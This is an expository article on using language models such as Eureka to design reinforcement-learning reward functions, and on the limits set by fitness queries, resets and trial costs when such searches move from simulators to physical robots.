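# Limits of simulation-based reward design by language models

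## How a language model searches for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number called the reward, and it learns to act in ways that increase the reward. A person normally writes the reward function, the code that computes this number, and getting it right takes skill and many attempts. Since 2023, researchers have given much of this work to large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code. The model writes a reward function, receives a report on how training went, and writes another.

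Most published successes come from simulators, programs that compute how a robot and its surroundings would move. Researchers can restart a simulated experiment at any moment and measure how well the robot did with a line of code. Real robots, homes and hospitals often lack one or both of these conveniences.

### States, actions and rewards

At every time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a walking robot's joints. The agent chooses an action, here the forces its motors apply, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks actions from what it observes. The reward function is code that takes the state and the action and returns a number. Training does not aim for the largest next number. It aims for a large discounted sum,

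$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward.

A trial (papers in the field usually say "episode") is one execution of a policy from a starting state to an end. A reset returns the environment to a starting state before the next trial. In a simulator, this means overwriting some numbers in memory. On hardware, somebody has to carry the robot back. A training run trains one policy on one reward function, which takes many trials and so, ordinarily, many resets.

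### Why people find rewards hard to write

The most faithful reward for a task is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, so an agent that starts with random movements may never receive the 1 and then has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore write dense rewards, which give partial credit for progress. For a grasping task, they might give some credit for moving the gripper near the object, more for touching it, and still more for lifting it. Added terms make learning easier, but they can also change which behavior earns the most reward.

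*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which most later language-model methods build on, cites the same survey as finding that 89% thought the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal.

The survey is small, but Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward function for a toy problem. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted rewards was not the intended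 one. One participant gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and 1 to being neither. With these rewards, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, since each step there earns 0.3 and the walk to the food risks the −1, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible. Most participants (83%) ranked situations like this at some point, and only 30% remarked that the agent adds up its rewards over time.

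How good a reward function is depends on the algorithm that learns from it, so reading the function is not enough to judge it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of reward functions for the same problem under different settings of the learning algorithm. One of those functions produced an average score between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. The practical way to evaluate a reward function is therefore to train a policy with it and see how the policy performs.

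### The reward design problem

The formal version of this search goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, in which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. They invented the hungry-and-thirsty grid, and in their version fitness goes up by one for each step the agent is not hungry, while drinking adds nothing. They tried all 3,240 reward functions on a coarse list of possible values. The best one gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 when it was neither. It beat every reward function that depended on hunger alone, even though hunger alone determines fitness. All the functions that beat the best hunger-only one penalized thirst, and the penalty worked best at about 0.04. When the reward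 for not being thirsty was too high, the agent ate too rarely.

Ma and colleagues credit their definition of the reward design problem to this line of work. It is a tuple

$$P = \langle M, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A}_M, F \rangle .$$

$M$ is the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which actions change states. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions under consideration. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy trained on it in $M$. $F$ is the fitness function, which takes a policy and returns a number for how well it does the task. The aim, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes it in a benchmark of such methods, is to find

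$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right].$$

The expectation is there because training involves chance, and two runs on the same reward function give two different policies.

Ma and colleagues specify in their definition that the fitness function $F$ "may only be accessed via policy queries." In each fitness query, the designer submits a finished policy and gets back a number, but can't see how the number was computed or which change to the reward code would raise it. To learn anything about a new candidate reward, the designer has to train a policy with it and then make at least one query.

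Singh and colleagues' 2009 paper contains no such clause, and its $F$ scores the agent's whole history, including every mistake made while learning, whereas the $F$ in *Eureka* scores the final policy. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, where a robot that falls ten thousand times while learning to walk well uses only computing time. When learning itself can cause damage, the 2009 version is closer to what a designer cares about.

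### Eureka's algorithm

Eureka takes as input a short description of the task, the environment's source code, a language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) and the fitness function. A script trims the source code to the part that exposes the state variables, leaving out any reward code that came with the environment. From this the model can learn the names of variables to use in a reward, such as the one for fingertip positions. The prompt adds generic advice on format but no sample reward for the task. The model must return the reward's components separately as well as their total, and it must not invent variables.

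The algorithm uses that prompt to sample 16 candidate rewards independently from the model. Some of them crash, but sampling a batch protects against this. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

The next line of the published pseudocode, $s_k = F(R_k)$, is written as a single function call but involves nearly all of the work. $F$ takes a policy as input, not a reward function, so before scoring each working candidate, Eureka trains a policy on it with one run of a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization.

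The candidate with the highest score goes back into the prompt with a text report, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The report lists the value of each reward component, and of $F$, at intervals through the training run, so the search queries $F$ on half-trained policies as well as finished ones. It comes with rules of thumb, such as rewriting the whole function if success stays near zero, and rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component that hardly changes during training. The model then writes 16 variations on this candidate, and older attempts drop out of the prompt.

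The algorithm also saves the best reward function found so far, so a poor iteration can give the next one a weaker parent without losing the best result. Each search stops after 5 iterations. Eureka runs 5 searches from scratch for each environment, because a single search may settle on a mediocre idea. That makes up to 400 training runs per task ($16 \times 5 \times 5$), or fewer if some of the code fails to run.

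One of the shortest programs in the paper is for a simulated robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Without its type declarations, and with some variables renamed, it amounts to this:

```python
def compute_reward(object_rot, goal_rot):
    # overlap equals 1 when the two orientations match
    overlap = (object_rot * goal_rot).sum(dim=1)
    mismatch = (overlap - 1).abs() / 2
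    # near 1 at the target, dropping off steeply away from it
    rotation = torch.exp(-20 * mismatch)
    return rotation, {"rotation_reward": rotation}
```

The two inputs are quaternions, which describe an orientation with four numbers. The fitness function for this task counts how many targets in a row the hand reaches. The policy trained on this program scored 9.29. According to the report, the rotation component rose from 0.03 to about 0.3 early on and then stayed flat, while the number of successes kept rising. GPT-4 judged the component mostly adequate and added a penalty for high angular velocity to encourage stable spinning. The policy trained on the new version scored 10.43.

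Both programs contain a mistake. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the code gives the negative the lowest possible reward. The new penalty is $e^{-10(v-5)}$ for speeds $v$ above 5, so it is largest just past the threshold and nearly zero when the object spins fast, the opposite of what the accompanying explanation describes. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and Eureka selects only on $F$. With one training run per candidate, part of the increase may be luck.

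Reward functions from a single batch can differ widely in how well they train a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one Eureka iteration on a simulated arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. Each was then used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of trials and the worst in none.

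### The 2023 results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, all in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Nine of the tasks were standard ones, such as balancing a pole or making a four-legged robot run. The other twenty required two robot hands to work together, for example to pass an object between them or pour from a kettle. They compared Eureka's rewards with the dense rewards that the researchers who built the tasks had written by hand.

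The headline was that Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert ones on 83% of the tasks, with a mean normalized gain of 52%. On the nine standard tasks the normalized score is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|},$$

where each term is the fitness of a policy and "Sparse" stands for one trained directly on $F$. When the human-written reward beats the sparse one, a score of 1 means parity with the expert.

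The 83% matches 24 of the 29 tasks, which Ma and colleagues describe in the body of the paper as tasks where Eureka did better than the human reward or about as well. Before averaging the gains, they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 because a few tasks had very high scores (on opening a cabinet, one Eureka reward reached 11.98). They also used the best of five searches for each task, not the typical one. The result is still strong for a method that received no task-specific help. Scores fell when they removed the text report or the later iterations. The same method, with training in stages, taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

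Eureka is now a baseline. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods in October 2026, most of them with 40 training runs per search. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The results did not consistently distinguish the other five methods, including Eureka. A combination of simple components from several methods then outperformed REvolve. All of these comparisons took place in simulation, though DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, transfers policies trained in simulation to a physical robot.

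### Two conditions: queryable and resettable

A fitness function is queryable if the search can practically evaluate it on any policy, as many times as needed. An environment is resettable if the experimenter can return it at will to the same distribution of starting states. For example, a walking robot may begin each trial in a slightly different pose, as long as every candidate's policy starts from the same distribution of poses.

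In Isaac Gym both conditions hold so fully that they are easy to overlook. Each of the 29 tasks has a fitness function of one or two lines of code. For a running robot, the code returns the distance gained since the last step (dense fitness). For the cabinet, it returns 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise (binary fitness). Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that such code may read simulator quantities that the robot itself could never observe.

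Ma and colleagues' definition does not mention resets. Their $M$ contains states, actions and transitions, whereas Booth and colleagues' version of the same formalism also includes a distribution of starting states. Eureka still depends on resets, both between trials during training and during scoring, where they allow it to test all 16 policies under the same conditions. Singh and colleagues' agents trained without resets, each running for 75,000 uninterrupted steps on the hungry-and-thirsty grid. But Singh and colleagues still tested every reward function with new agents in newly drawn grids, and it would be hard to compare reward functions fairly with less resetting than that.

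The optimization problem is written the same way whether or not the conditions hold. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states it in almost the same symbols and adds that $F$ may come from metrics a person supplies or from an automatic procedure. It assumes that one of these can provide a suitable $F$. Four tasks show how some of the conditions can hold while others fail.

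When a simulated robot learns to walk and is scored by speed, the simulator can instantly put it back on its feet and compute its speed exactly, for as many policies as the search trains. All of Eureka's benchmark tasks can be reset and scored automatically in this way. But speed doesn't capture everything a person wants from a gait, and Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic report with written human comments.

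**A simulated backflip.** The environment resets as easily as before, but there is no agreed measure of a good backflip. Code could check that the torso has turned through a full circle and that the feet are back on the ground, but a robot that rolls over its shoulder and scrambles up would also pass. Ma and colleagues concede that $F$ may not exist for many open-ended tasks. People also disagree about style. When two raters scored videos of simulated robots for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. A search on the backflip can still train its 16 policies, but it has no number to rank them by. It needs another judge, meaning the code, person or model that decides how good an outcome was.

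A robot tidying a home can reasonably be scored by counting the objects that ended up where they belong, but the room doesn't reset itself. Once the robot has put the toys in the box, somebody has to scatter them again in a comparable way before the next trial, and a broken cup can't be restored. Counting the objects takes a minute, but each test of a new policy needs a freshly untidy room. Li and colleagues make the general point that every test of a program in the physical world requires a trial, a training run or time on a robot, while ordinary software usually comes with tests that a programmer can rerun after each edit.

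In patient care, trials cannot be repeated from the same starting state, and success is hard to measure. A nurse cannot return a patient to yesterday's state to test a second policy on the same bath, and whether the bath went well depends partly on comfort and dignity, which sensors cannot measure. Simulation allows resets and provides a score, but it is doubtful how well that score reflects good care. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes simulated care tasks, such as scratching an itch on a patient's arm. On those tasks, raters' judgments of success correlated with the built-in score at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 on ordinary manipulation tasks such as opening drawers. Part of the reason is that video does not show the force of the robot's touch, which determines whether a scratch soothes or injures.

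## What the fitness score does during the search

Eureka ranks the candidates in each batch by their fitness score $F$, reports the winner's scores to the language model, and at the end returns the reward function with the highest score from the whole search. These uses of $F$ matter to a designer who has no fitness function for the backflip, or who has time for only a few tests of the tidying robot.

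### Removing one use at a time

If Eureka could not rank its candidates, each round would end with up to 16 trained policies and no basis for choosing which to build on. It could pick one at random, or write only one candidate per round and always revise that one, as the later method CARD does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that CARD shows the score to the language model but never uses it to choose between candidates.

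Ranking is more useful when the candidates differ more. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much candidates differed on DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions that one model wrote for the task, but only 0.3 points across training runs on the same reward function. A single training run there is enough to tell a good candidate from a bad one. On the simulated robots they tested, more of the variation came from chance in training and other unexplained sources, so a high score there is more likely to be due to luck.

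Without the fitness score in its report, the model would still see how each reward component changed during training, and Eureka could still rank the candidate reward functions. But the model could not tell whether those changes had anything to do with the task. In the robot-hand example, GPT-4 would have had good reason to replace the flat rotation component, because only the rising number of successes showed that it worked.

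Choosing the final reward function from the winners of each round takes the fewest comparisons. If scores could not be compared across rounds, the search would return its latest winner, even if an earlier one was better. A person could make this choice by watching a handful of finished policies, but would have to watch hundreds to rank every batch.

The published scores also depend on $F$ because, in each training run on a final reward function, Ma and colleagues used it to test the policy at ten points and counted only the best result. Anyone who wants to use the best-scoring version of the policy has to run the same ten tests to find it.

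### Dense and binary fitness

Ma and colleagues used fitness functions that the researchers who built the two benchmarks had already written. The code reads positions, angles and speeds directly from the simulator. Each of the nine Isaac tasks has its own measure, while the 20 two-handed tasks, which the paper calls Dexterity, are scored on whether the attempt succeeds.

| Task | Fitness | Kind |
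|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Time before it falls | Dense |
| Hover near a point | Minus the distance to the point | Dense |
| Follow velocity commands on four legs | Minus the error in linear and angular velocity | Dense |
| Run forward | Distance gained since the last step | Dense |
| Turn an object in one hand | Number of target orientations reached in a row | Count of successes |
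| Open a cabinet | 1 if the door has moved past 0.39 | Binary |
| Pour from a kettle with two hands | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Binary |
| Push two blocks with two hands | 1 if both arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does | Binary with half credit |

Some of these tests don't match their task descriptions. In the kettle task, the robot is supposed to pour water into a bucket, but the test checks only where the spout is, so a policy that holds the kettle in place and pours nothing would pass. Another task is officially described as closing an open door, but its test requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 apart, as they are when the door is open. Eureka passes that description to the model word for word. If the model writes a reward function that follows the description, the resulting policy scores zero, and that score is the only sign that something is wrong.

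Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. The binary tests used for the Dexterity tasks may explain part of this gap, but these two-handed tasks are harder in other ways too. Their policies receive about 400 numbers at each step and control 40 or 52 actions, whereas the Isaac task of balancing a pole on a cart needs only four numbers and one action.

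A dense fitness function can be a poor reward. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies directly on $F$ for seven of the Isaac tasks. The four-legged "ant" robot scored 0.14 that way, against 6.75 with the human-written reward, even though its fitness is simply forward progress. The Shadow Hand, a model of a human hand, scored 0.04 against 8.56. During a search, however, $F$ only has to rank policies after training, and a graded score has a clear advantage for this purpose because if none of 16 quadcopters hovers at the target, the search can still pick the one that came closest.

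In the same experiments, Eureka with GPT-4o writing the rewards scored 5.77 on the ant and 0.52 on the cabinet, the only one of the seven tasks with a purely binary fitness score. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it still scored 4.87 on the ant but only 0.01 on the cabinet. Binary scoring may explain at most part of the cabinet result, because the weaker model also did much worse at following velocity commands, where fitness is dense. For ten two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues raised the limit from 80 candidates to 512, but Eureka with GPT-4o-mini still reached less than half the success rate of the human-written rewards on tasks such as stacking blocks.

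Averaging over many trials turns a binary test into a graded score. Eureka reports the mean over many copies of the environment running in parallel, so a policy that succeeds in 2% of trials scores higher than one that never succeeds. On a physical robot with ten trials per policy, the 2% policy would fail all ten 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$).

### When every candidate scores zero

Binary fitness causes the most trouble early in a search, before any policy has succeeded. Suppose each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of training a policy with any measured success. The chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one is

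$$1-(1-p)^{16},$$

which is 56% for $p = 0.05$ and 15% for $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, a designer would need 230 candidates for a 90% chance of at least one success. Independence is a fair assumption for the first round, when Eureka samples all 16 candidates from the same prompt. If $p$ stayed at 0.01 throughout, the 400 candidates of a full Eureka experiment would almost certainly include a success (98%). At $p = 0.001$ the chance would be only 33%.

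When all 16 candidates score zero, the tie-breaking rule alone determines the next parent. *ORSO* (2024), which studies how to divide training time among candidate rewards, acknowledges that the first set may contain no effective reward function and therefore samples and evolves new sets. Gao and colleagues add a second signal by asking the language model how likely each reward function is to produce an expert policy, then using the answer to decide which branches of the search to explore. The model's guess can break ties, but it is not based on observing the trained policy.

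Training statistics can be useful even when the success rate is zero. Ma and colleagues give an example from the kettle task, in a variant where Eureka starts from the human-written reward function. Success stayed at 0.00 in all ten snapshots of the training run, but the summed distance from the right hand's fingertips to the kettle handle fell from 0.93 to about 0.4, and the left hand also moved closer to the bucket handle. The reward term for bringing the spout to the bucket stayed near zero.

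The reason is in the code, where the spout term switched on only when both hands were close to their handles. Its value was then $0.5 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance from the spout to the bucket handle, so switching it on lowered the reward whenever $d$ was above 0.25. GPT-4 noted the term's small values, changed the formula to $1 - 2d$ and multiplied it by five. It also weakened the penalties for distance between hands and handles. The best revision reached a success rate of 0.91, compared with 0.11 for the human-written reward. Eureka had instructed GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function when success stays near zero, but GPT-4 kept the structure, which turned out well. GPT-4 could identify the term that needed changing from the statistics, but Eureka still needed $F$ to find out which revision worked.

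If a reward component rises during training, the agent has learned to collect it, but collecting it may not help with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the average reward with the success rate after a short training run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, their program warns the model that the agent may be collecting partial credit without finishing. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the added reward may be too weak to guide the agent. A success rate of zero is useful because it distinguishes both cases from a reward that works.

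With up to three such revisions, the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 was 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for an agent trained on the original sparse reward. Results were much worse when the model received only the numbers, without the diagnoses. A fixed description of common failures recovered much of the loss, so much of the benefit came from general advice that did not depend on the run. When Wang and colleagues gave models the same advice for their first attempts, revision produced no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks. The warnings also misfired on tasks with running robots, which have a dense default reward and no success test to compare it with.

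Near-zero scores also make rankings unreliable when the search cuts training short. Li and colleagues' survey describes a study called RHyVE, which compared reward functions through short training runs from a shared starting policy. The comparisons were unreliable until that policy passed a competence threshold, which differed between tasks.

### How much reflection and iteration add

In one of two tests that removed parts of Eureka, Ma and colleagues left the reward components out of the report and kept only the values of $F$. The average normalized score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks that have many state variables. The report still showed the model whether a reward function worked, but gave it less information about what to change. They did not run the opposite test, keeping the components and removing $F$.

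In the other test, Ma and colleagues replaced two rounds of 16 candidates with one round of 32 first attempts. Eureka's two rounds did better on both groups of tasks, and the researchers concluded that the evolutionary search was indispensable. This comparison covers only the first 32 of the 80 candidates in a full search.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later reported the comparison with all 80 candidates on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. One round of 80 did about as well as five rounds of 16, with an average success rate 0.01 higher and a confidence interval that reached down to zero. With only 16 candidates in total, the arrangement made no difference on seven of the ten tasks. On three harder ones, including picking up an object and placing it, a single round did worst. Feedback therefore seems most useful when the budget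 is small and the task is still unsolved. With more candidates, choosing the best of many first attempts can replace feedback, and that choice depends entirely on $F$.

The two papers used different tasks and very different models (GPT-4 in 2023, Claude Opus 5 in 2026). A stronger model probably writes better first attempts and so has less to gain from feedback.

### BIRD and its 30 design choices

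The 2026 experiments come from BIRD, a program that represents 14 published methods as settings of one shared loop. When two methods share a step, such as keeping only the highest-scoring candidate, they run the same code for it. Each search in the main comparison runs five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD's, which trains only four policies in total. Claude Opus 5 writes every reward function, and all methods use the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. The 21 tasks are the ten from Meta-World, five standard control problems such as hopping, four care tasks from the Assistax benchmark, and walking and crawling from HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid robot.

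In a separate experiment, BIRD switched 30 design choices on one at a time in Eureka, CARD and a third method called RDA (Reward Design Agent), across nine tasks. Only four of the choices clearly helped:

- ranking candidates by task success
- testing the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward function
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

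The first of these concerns what $F$ measures, and the second reduces how often the search has to measure it. Eureka finds the best moment in a training run by measuring $F$ repeatedly, whereas the second choice uses the reward the agent has already collected, so it needs no extra measurements.

Several ways of giving the model more numbers showed no clear benefit, including the fitness score itself and separate feedback on each reward component. Returning the best reward function of the whole search did not clearly help either. These results seem to conflict with the 28.6% loss in Ma and colleagues' test, although differences in models and tasks may explain this. BIRD's nine tasks may also have been too few to detect small effects. Together, the experiments suggest that ranking is the most important use of $F$ in a search.

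Some methods don't use $F$ even there. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a method supervised if it uses the benchmark's score during the search and unsupervised if it doesn't. RDA is unsupervised. It gives frames from a video of each policy to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and ranks the policies by the model's estimate of how fully each one completes the task.

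Starting from RDA, the benchmark's developers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks to develop a method they call ERA-U. They then made a supervised version, ERA-S, by changing one setting: the search ranked candidates by the environment's supplied reward function, or by the success test on Meta-World, instead of by a model's rating of the video. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of the six published methods. Good choices elsewhere in the loop thus made up for much of the disadvantage of using a model's rating. However, the developers used measured success rates to choose among the 24 configurations, so ERA-U's design depends partly on $F$ even though its searches never query it.

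### High scores for the wrong behavior

Everything so far assumes that a higher score means a better policy. To check this, two of BIRD's developers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully each policy completed the task and how natural its behavior looked, both on five-point scales. On HumanoidBench, the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's own score was only 0.26.

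The HumanoidBench score multiplies terms for posture, speed near one meter per second and low effort. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward. These nine flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all of them unnatural. To test whether this problem was specific to reinforcement learning, the developers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backward and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward.

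Only two people rated these clips for naturalness, and both had helped build the benchmark, but they hardly disagreed, giving the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 ratings. The hand-written policies rock in place, which anyone can see is not walking, so judging them doesn't require raters.

The HumanoidBench score is dense, exact and can be queried for any policy with almost no effort, and the supervised searches ranked their candidates by it. But policies can score well by flailing, and a better search would not solve this problem because it may only find more effective ways to flail. Assistax reports a more worrying case, in which a policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reward while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

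Information beyond the score can help. Li and colleagues report that on HumanoidBench, policies from RDA followed the written instructions better than those from a version of Eureka that received only numerical statistics (0.70 versus 0.47). A language model, GPT-4.1, judged that comparison.

Writing a better fitness function can be as hard as writing the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the method to a racing game, gives this as a reason to search without access to $F$. Success may be too vague or too complex to express as a number, it argues, and an expert's judgment may be too expensive to request during training. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* has the language model write the evaluation measures from a description of the goal, and reports better policies than Eureka's without any metric from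 a person. The risk, as Li and colleagues note for generated tasks, is that a model can build the same misreading into both the task and its test. In the door example, a model working only from the faulty description could write a reward for closing the door and a test that confirms the door is closed.

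## How many trials a search needs, and how to need fewer

A full Eureka experiment, with 25 rounds of 16 candidates, can take 400 training runs, and every policy it trains also has to be tested. This is feasible in a simulator. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts one round of such a search on two-handed tasks at about an hour on eight data-center GPUs, so 25 rounds would take roughly a day. But a physical robot cannot run faster than real time, and a laboratory often has only one.

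### Simulator steps as robot time

ROOT, a recent reward-design method, gives each candidate about 98 million steps in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 23 days without a pause to do the same. A search with 80 candidates would take about five years, and one with Eureka's full 400 would take about 25, not counting the time to reset the robot after each trial.

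Other training budgets give very different answers at the same assumed speed:

| Training per candidate | One candidate | 80 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 98 million steps (ROOT, in Isaac Lab) | 23 days | 5 years |
| 10 million steps (simulated crowd navigation) | 2.3 days | 6 months |
| 1 million steps (simulated tabletop tasks) | 5.6 hours | 19 days |
| 20 minutes (a real four-legged robot learning to walk) | 20 minutes | 27 hours |

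The last row comes from *A Walk in the Park* (2022), in which Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a physical robot to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. Much of the five-year figure therefore reflects how people train in fast simulators. Proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm for training in these simulators, uses each batch of experience for one round of updates and then discards it, which makes sense when thousands of simulated robots produce the next batch within seconds. Algorithms for real robots store every step and learn from it many times.

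The 27-hour estimate is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the robot learns as quickly from every candidate reward as from the one those researchers had already settled on. A poor candidate also takes the full 20 minutes, since nobody can tell sooner that it won't work, and some candidates will make the robot throw itself around. Manipulation tasks may need far longer than walking. Still, a search on hardware need not take years. With an efficient learner and a task that it learns quickly, the training part of a search could fit into a working week.

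### What it costs to measure a policy

Once training is that quick, testing becomes the larger expense. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60% of trials and another in 70%. The usual standard for telling them apart is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials each policy needs is then about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 350 .$$

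At 20 seconds each, those trials take two hours per policy. Testing 80 policies would take six and a half days of continuous running, nearly six times as long as the 27 hours of training. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, close comparisons need far more trials. Separating 60% from 65% takes almost 1,500 per policy.

A search can use fewer trials because it doesn't have to establish every ranking beyond doubt. About 20 trials each are enough to separate a 30% success rate from a 70% one, and candidates often differ by at least that much early in a search. On a task like the DoorKey grid world, a few trials per policy would separate most of the good ones from the bad. Ranking gets harder when the search has several decent candidates. With ten trials each, a 60% policy scores higher than a 70% policy in 24% of comparisons and ties with it in another 17%. A sensible designer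 would run a few trials on every candidate and save the long tests for the last two or three.

Long tests don't reduce the effect of chance during training. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained eight policies on the same hand-designed reward for opening a simulated cabinet, changing only the random seed. The peak success scores were 0.251, 0.026, 0.146, 0.000, 0.003, 0.602, 0.689 and 0.002. A search that gives each candidate one training run, as Eureka does, could have ranked this reward first or last. On a task like this, a designer also has to multiply the robot time in the table by the number of repeated runs.

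### Stopping weak candidates early

One way to save compute is to stop training candidates that are doing badly. *ORSO* treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. The algorithm starts a separate policy for each candidate reward and gives most of the training to good candidates. At each step it picks one candidate, trains that candidate's policy for a hundredth of a normal training run, measures the policy's fitness, and updates its estimate of how promising the candidate is.

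The algorithm had a total training budget equivalent to 5, 10 or 15 full runs to divide among 4, 8 or 16 reward functions that GPT-4 had written. With a budget of 10 runs or more, the average result over six Isaac Gym tasks was better than with the human-written rewards. At 15 runs, it was 56% better than training every candidate to the end with the same budget. On the four-legged ant, the best selection rule found an effective reward among 96 candidates within the equivalent of 15 full runs. Rules that commit sooner to the leading candidate did worse on this task, and on average they did not beat the human-written reward.

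Fifteen training runs would take a robot 11 months at ROOT's budget and five hours at 20 minutes a run. ORSO reduces training but needs more fitness measurements. If it measures fitness after every hundredth of a run, fifteen runs require 1,500 measurements. These take almost no time in a simulator, but on a robot, with ten 20-second trials for each measurement, they would take three and a half days. The training trials could also serve as test trials, but then something would have to score every one of them. The method also needs a task reward from the start. The ORSO paper names this as the method's main limitation and gives a four-legged robot's "nice" gait as an example of something hard to write down.

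The candidate with the best early scores can also turn out to be the wrong choice. ORSO's theoretical limit on wasted training depends on the best candidate having the highest cumulative score at every stage, which may not hold. For example, a reward for moving toward a cabinet handle helps an untrained policy start learning. A policy rewarded only for opening the door may learn nothing for a long time and then end up better.

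Wu and colleagues tested this directly with three hand-designed rewards for the cabinet task. They copied a partly trained policy once for each reward, trained each copy a little further on its own reward, and compared the results. They repeated the comparison from four points in training and with four lengths of extra training, between 50 and 400 updates.

Starting from the policy saved at update 500, no length of extra training reliably separated the rewards. The reward that won most often from that point never won from any later one, so a search that chose at this stage would have kept the wrong reward. At update 1,000, the two longer comparisons agreed on a winner. At update 1,500, every repeat with 100 further updates picked one reward and every repeat with 400 picked another. Repeating a short comparison is therefore not a safeguard, since it can give the same misleading answer every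 time. At update 2,000, none of the comparisons met the researchers' standard for being informative, so there may be no single level of policy competence above which rankings can be trusted.

Wu and colleagues also tried training on an easy, dense reward first and then switching to the one closer to the task. Mean peak success rose from 0.215 to 0.389 over eight runs, but the runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.305). With that much variation, reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 34 runs of each kind. When they gave the plain method the extra training time that the comparisons had used, its peak rose to 0.339, close to the switching schedule's. The schedule did keep more of its success by the end of training, 0.163 against 0.019.

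### Proxies and frozen policies

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, use cheap tests first and full training last. Their simulated robot is a disc that has to cross a 12-meter square among up to 20 walking people. The search keeps eight candidate rewards and works in three stages:

1. For ten generations it trains nothing. It checks whether each reward function ranks recorded journeys in the same order as a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions.
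2. For 16 rounds it trains a small policy on each candidate for only 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the code according to the results.
3. For three rounds it trains full policies for 10 million steps each.

Nearly all of the improvement in success rate came before the third stage, which was the most resource-intensive. Policies trained on an existing hand-written reward succeeded in 89.4% of trials, compared with 90.1% for rewards from the first stage and 92.9% for rewards from the second. The third stage raised the rate to 93.2%, a gain within the margin of error. It also cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% of trials, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

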